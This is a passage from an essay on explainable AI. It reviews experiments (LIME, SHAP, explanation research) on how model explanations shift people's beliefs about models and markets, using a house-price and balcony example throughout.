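The owner in this example learns what the model does, which may differ from what buyers do. Suppose the model adds 20,000 to its predicted price for a third balcony because it extends a linear trend beyond its data, while buyers would pay only 5,000 more. The owner initially guesses 5,000 for both the model and the buyers. A faithful explanation reduces her error about the model from 15,000 to zero. If she concludes that buyers would also pay 20,000, her error about the market rises from zero to 15,000, and she might spend 12,000 on a balcony that adds 5,000 to the sale price.

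The New York experiments showed a similar split. People who saw a simple model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, but they sometimes corrected its absurd predictions less. Even a model that predicts prices well can mislead people about causes. For example, a district's share of Green Party voters might help predict its prices because it reflects who can afford to live there, even though the votes don't raise prices.

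### Lay investors and LIME

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested whether explanations change people's beliefs about the world as well as their beliefs about a model. In Study 1, 607 lay people played an investment game online. They saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and decided whether to invest 10 units of money. An investor got back 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise.

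Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, then the original ten again without help. In the middle stage, one group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw coloured LIME bars for the ten traits. Nobody received feedback between decisions. Bauer and colleagues inferred participants' beliefs by estimating how strongly each trait affected the chance that a participant would invest.

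Predictions alone did not significantly change these weights in the final stage. The table shows what the explanations added.

| Trait | What the bars showed | Change in weight while the bars were visible | Change in weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong evidence against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong evidence for repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −45% | Not significant |

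At the start, participants relied on agreeableness more than on any other trait. They relied on it less while they could see that it hardly mattered to the AI, then went back to relying on it as before. The changes lasted only for competitiveness and patience, where the bars matched the direction of participants' existing beliefs. But one contradicted trait is weak evidence that explanations generally have a more lasting effect when they confirm beliefs than when they contradict them, and people may just forget a short bar sooner than a long one.

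The explanations also made decisions worse. Both groups chose correctly about 60% of the time at first. In the final stage, accuracy was 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions and 56.5% for those who had also seen explanations.

Much of the problem came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw the bars overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the other group. They made the right decision in 53.5% of these cases, compared with 78.9% for the other group. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, but the long negative bar led people to count it again. An owner might make the same mistake if a website enlarged the attribution for balconies because they are rare.

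### Estate agents and SHAP

Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 real-estate professionals for Study 2 through a German trade association. The flats they priced differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), balcony (present or absent) and the district's share of Green voters (below, at or above the city average). The study directly measures beliefs about individual features, but it does not test rarity, because a balcony is an ordinary feature here.

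The experts used sliders, from −2,500 to +2,500 euros, to show how much they thought each feature changed a flat's listing price per square metre. They did this for four flats at the beginning and again near the end. In between, they priced eight other flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros.

Experts changed their beliefs by an average of 166 euros without help, 165 euros when they saw only predictions and 299 euros when they saw SHAP values. The additional change was towards the SHAP values.

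Yet the predictions contained information about the balcony's effect. The three features allow only 12 combinations, and each expert priced eight different ones, so at least two pairs of flats must have differed only in the balcony. Subtracting one predicted price from the other would have given the model's balcony effect for that pair. The experts apparently didn't make such comparisons, or didn't let them change their beliefs.

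### Do people accept only what they already believe?

Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if the SHAP value had the same sign as the expert's initial belief, as it did in 49.6% of cases. They then estimated how closely the experts' final beliefs followed the SHAP values. A value of 0.30 in the table means that a SHAP value 100 euros higher went with a final belief 30 euros higher.

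| Initial belief | Conflicting explanation | Confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Overall, confirming explanations influenced the experts' beliefs about 50% more than conflicting ones, though conflicting ones still had an effect. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference was not statistically significant. Confident experts followed confirming explanations as closely as unsure experts did, but followed conflicting ones only a third as closely.

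Bauer and colleagues interpret this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. They argue that someone who updated her beliefs by the rules of probability would give both kinds of explanation the same weight. That is true if she knows how reliable the explanations are, but if she doesn't, an explanation that contradicts something she has good reason to believe is also evidence that the model is poor. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz's 2021 working paper, also called *Expl(AI)ned*, found that trust in the AI's accuracy influenced how explanations changed beliefs in an investment game. Some of the asymmetry among the experts could therefore be reasonable distrust.

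Comparing signs is also a crude test of agreement because it ignores the size of the difference. An expert who thinks a balcony adds 50 euros and reads that it adds 600 has received a "confirming" explanation, although the amounts differ by 550, while one who thinks it subtracts 50 and reads that it adds 50 has received a "conflicting" explanation over a difference of only 100. Most owners already believe that balconies add something, so an explanation in which they add far more than expected would count as confirming. The study gives some reason to think owners would accept it, whether or not the amount is right for the market.

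### Carrying a belief to another city

Finally, the experts priced a flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, this time without help. For Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had shown that a high share of Green voters added about 652 euros per square metre and a low share subtracted about 613.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz (euros per square metre) | No help earlier | Predictions earlier | Predictions and SHAP earlier |
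|---|---|---|---|
| Low share of Green voters | 4,752 | 5,141 | 3,140 |
| High share of Green voters | 5,231 | 4,600 | 6,092 |

Among experts who had seen SHAP values, estimates for the two kinds of district differed by 2,952 euros, more than twice the 1,265 euros they had seen for the western cities. Among experts who had no help, the difference was 479 euros. The effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed the most, which suggests that they applied the new belief to these districts too. However, each average comes from only about 25 people, and the evidence for districts with many Green voters is weak (p < 0.1).

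Bauer and colleagues describe Chemnitz as a market where the pattern does not exist. The spillover changed the estimates considerably, but the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

A small study in *Transferable XAI* (2026) found the same habit in a different setting. Participants who had an explanation for one prediction task applied it to a related task where the factors worked differently. One of them did "mental math" with the numbers from the wrong task. Giving participants a separate explanation for each task was a poor remedy because they found it burdensome to remember both. They understood the differences better when the explanation showed how each factor changed from one task to the other. Similarly, if users have learned how much a balcony adds to the price in one city, a website could show them how much it adds in others.

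### Does surprise help people learn?

Honegger bases the case for unusual features on the idea that people learn by explaining outcomes they did not expect. Some evidence links surprise to learning. Dolan (2021), in *Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction errors helps to change false beliefs*, describes research in which people updated their beliefs in proportion to the gap between what they had thought and the truth. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) proposes that people respond similarly to AI recommendations, shifting their views at least as far when a recommendation contradicts them more strongly.

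Someone who always moves their estimate 30% of the way towards new information will move it by 3,000 after an error of 10,000 and by 30,000 after an error of 100,000. Larger updates after larger errors therefore do not show that surprise makes people learn more efficiently. In the worked example, doubling the unexpected amount would double both updates, and nine-tenths of that amount would still go to the location.

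People also often report no change in belief. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants found out whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the rating stayed the same. Ratings were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person had expected. People round their answers, so an unchanged rating could hide a small change in belief. The ratings also concerned the AI's accuracy rather than the effect of any feature.

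Confident mistakes are a harder test because they should produce the most surprise. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, people answered science questions, rated their confidence and then saw the correct answers. They were more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence. A week later, they corrected fewer errors overall, and the high-confidence errors were more likely to come back.

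Unlike the science students, the confident estate agents resisted correction from the start. One likely reason is that the students received the correct answer, whereas the agents received a model's prediction about a market they knew well. A surprising explanation may need support from actual sales to correct a firm belief.

Memory experiments also disagree. *Mnemonic prediction errors promote detailed memories* found that people remembered objects better when the objects violated their expectations, but only if those expectations were strong. In *From Generating to Violating Predictions*, recognition was better after small violations than after medium or large ones. Both studies tested memory for particular items, and an owner could vividly remember a house with three balconies without knowing how much a balcony is worth.

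### Explaining when there are exceptions

An explanation of one odd house can also lead people to a rule that is too broad. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked 240 people to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour and a feature suited to a hot or cold climate. For some participants, climate predicted the category perfectly. For others, two vehicles were exceptions, so participants could sort every vehicle correctly only by using the colours.

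After seeing each correct answer, participants in half of the conditions had to explain why the vehicle belonged to its category, while the rest had to say whatever they were thinking. When there were exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned the climate features better and the individual colours worse.

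A second experiment, with 164 participants, used descriptions of people who rarely or often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted giving, either perfectly or with two exceptions each. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were perfect. When the patterns had exceptions, explainers made more errors, particularly on the exceptions, and still did so in the last of five rounds.

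Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, examined whether people who explain what they are learning would settle for a rule with predictable exceptions. Participants learned which imaginary creatures ate flies and which ate crabs. Habitat predicted the diet of six of the eight creatures. In one version, the two exceptions were both newborns, so "habitat, except for newborns" worked every time. A less obvious rule, based on whether the snout pointed up or down, had no exceptions. Explaining made people more likely to find the snout rule, and the newborn rule did not clearly reduce this effect. The evidence is modest because, in the first experiment, the effect was not significant in the newborn version alone.

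These experiments suggest two mistakes that the owner of the balcony house could make if she already believes that size determines price. She might keep that rule and treat her own house as noise, or she might turn the exception into a new rule, such as "balconies are what buyers pay for". Williams and colleagues raise the second possibility when they suggest that explaining a single unrepresentative observation can produce the kind of belief behind stereotypes, but their experiments bear more directly on the first.

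The participants also had to produce their own explanations, whereas a website supplies one. The website could limit both mistakes by stating how many houses the explanation applies to, for example: "The model adds 100,000 for three balconies. This affects 1 house in 100. For most houses, size and location matter more."

### When a contradiction lowers confidence

A conflicting explanation can be useful even if people keep their old beliefs. *Knowing (Not) to Know* studied *metacognition*, people's judgements about their own thinking. In its first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to price four flats to within 10% and could delegate the pricing of any flat to an AI without seeing its prediction. Beforehand, one group saw SHAP plots of how each feature generally affected the AI's prices.

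Without the plots, agents expected to get 54.2% of their prices right and got 10.8% right. With the plots, they expected 43.7% and got 14.4%, which was not a significant improvement in skill. They were still badly overconfident, but they delegated 54% of the flats instead of 41%, and the average error across all flats fell from about 335,000 to 184,000 euros. Delegating every flat would have reduced it to about 114,000.

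The agents mainly learned to doubt themselves. They showed no sign of having learned about the market or the model, since they weighted the features as before when setting their own prices and became no better at guessing what the AI would predict.

In the second experiment, researchers recruited 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, and 152 remained after exclusions. Explanations reduced overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points, mainly among people who said the AI's approach differed from their own. The researchers did not assign people to agree or disagree with the AI, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed.

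This result is compatible with the findings of Bauer and colleagues, although the two may seem to conflict. A contradiction may make a confident expert less sure of her judgement without persuading her to adopt the model's view. The explanations also differed, since Bauer and colleagues showed attributions for individual cases and the later study showed general patterns. However, lower confidence is an improvement only if it is warranted. Participants in the loan experiment also lost some confidence on the loans that people usually judged well. A model that had learned a false pattern could likewise make a good estate agent doubt herself for no reason.

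### Fitting beliefs or correcting them

If people resist explanations that contradict their beliefs, a designer might be tempted to give them ones they will accept. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar lists consistency with prior beliefs among the properties of a good explanation. His example is a model in which greater size lowers the predicted price of a few houses. Most people would reject that explanation, although the model may have learned the relationship because it improves the predictions.

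As a remedy, Molnar suggests changing the model. A *monotonicity constraint* lets a feature affect the prediction in only one direction, so a larger size could never reduce the predicted price. Linear models have this property automatically. The explanation then agrees with what people believe and is still faithful to the model, but Molnar warns that building prior beliefs into a model would probably reduce its predictive accuracy a lot.

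Honegger accepts that people often ignore information that contradicts their beliefs, but he considers it counter-productive to build consistency with those beliefs into an explanation method. Prior knowledge is often valid only in a specific domain, so fitting explanations to it conflicts with truthfulness.

Honegger is right about explanation methods, since an attribution that changed with the reader's opinions would no longer describe the model. But the same objection applies to his own proposal to raise the attributions of unusual features.

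Molnar's constraint avoids that problem, but it restricts only the direction of an effect. It can rule out a negative effect of size, but it doesn't determine whether a third balcony should add 5,000 or 100,000. Bauer and colleagues' results also suggest that if a constraint makes every attribution point in the direction people expect, they may accept the amounts more readily, including wrong ones.

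A website can use the owner's beliefs to decide what to tell her without changing the model or its attributions. Spillner and colleagues propose that an explanation given after a surprise should show how the system's assessment differs from the user's and leave out what is obvious to her. For the owner who expected 875,000, it could read, "The model values your location as you did, but it adds 25,000 more for your balconies than you expected." This tells her which of her beliefs differs from the model, and she can check recent sales to see whether she or the model is right.

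To write that sentence, the website would have to ask her what she thinks each feature is worth, as Bauer and colleagues did with their sliders. Her overall estimate is not enough, because another owner could arrive at the same 875,000 while valuing the balconies correctly and the location 25,000 too low.
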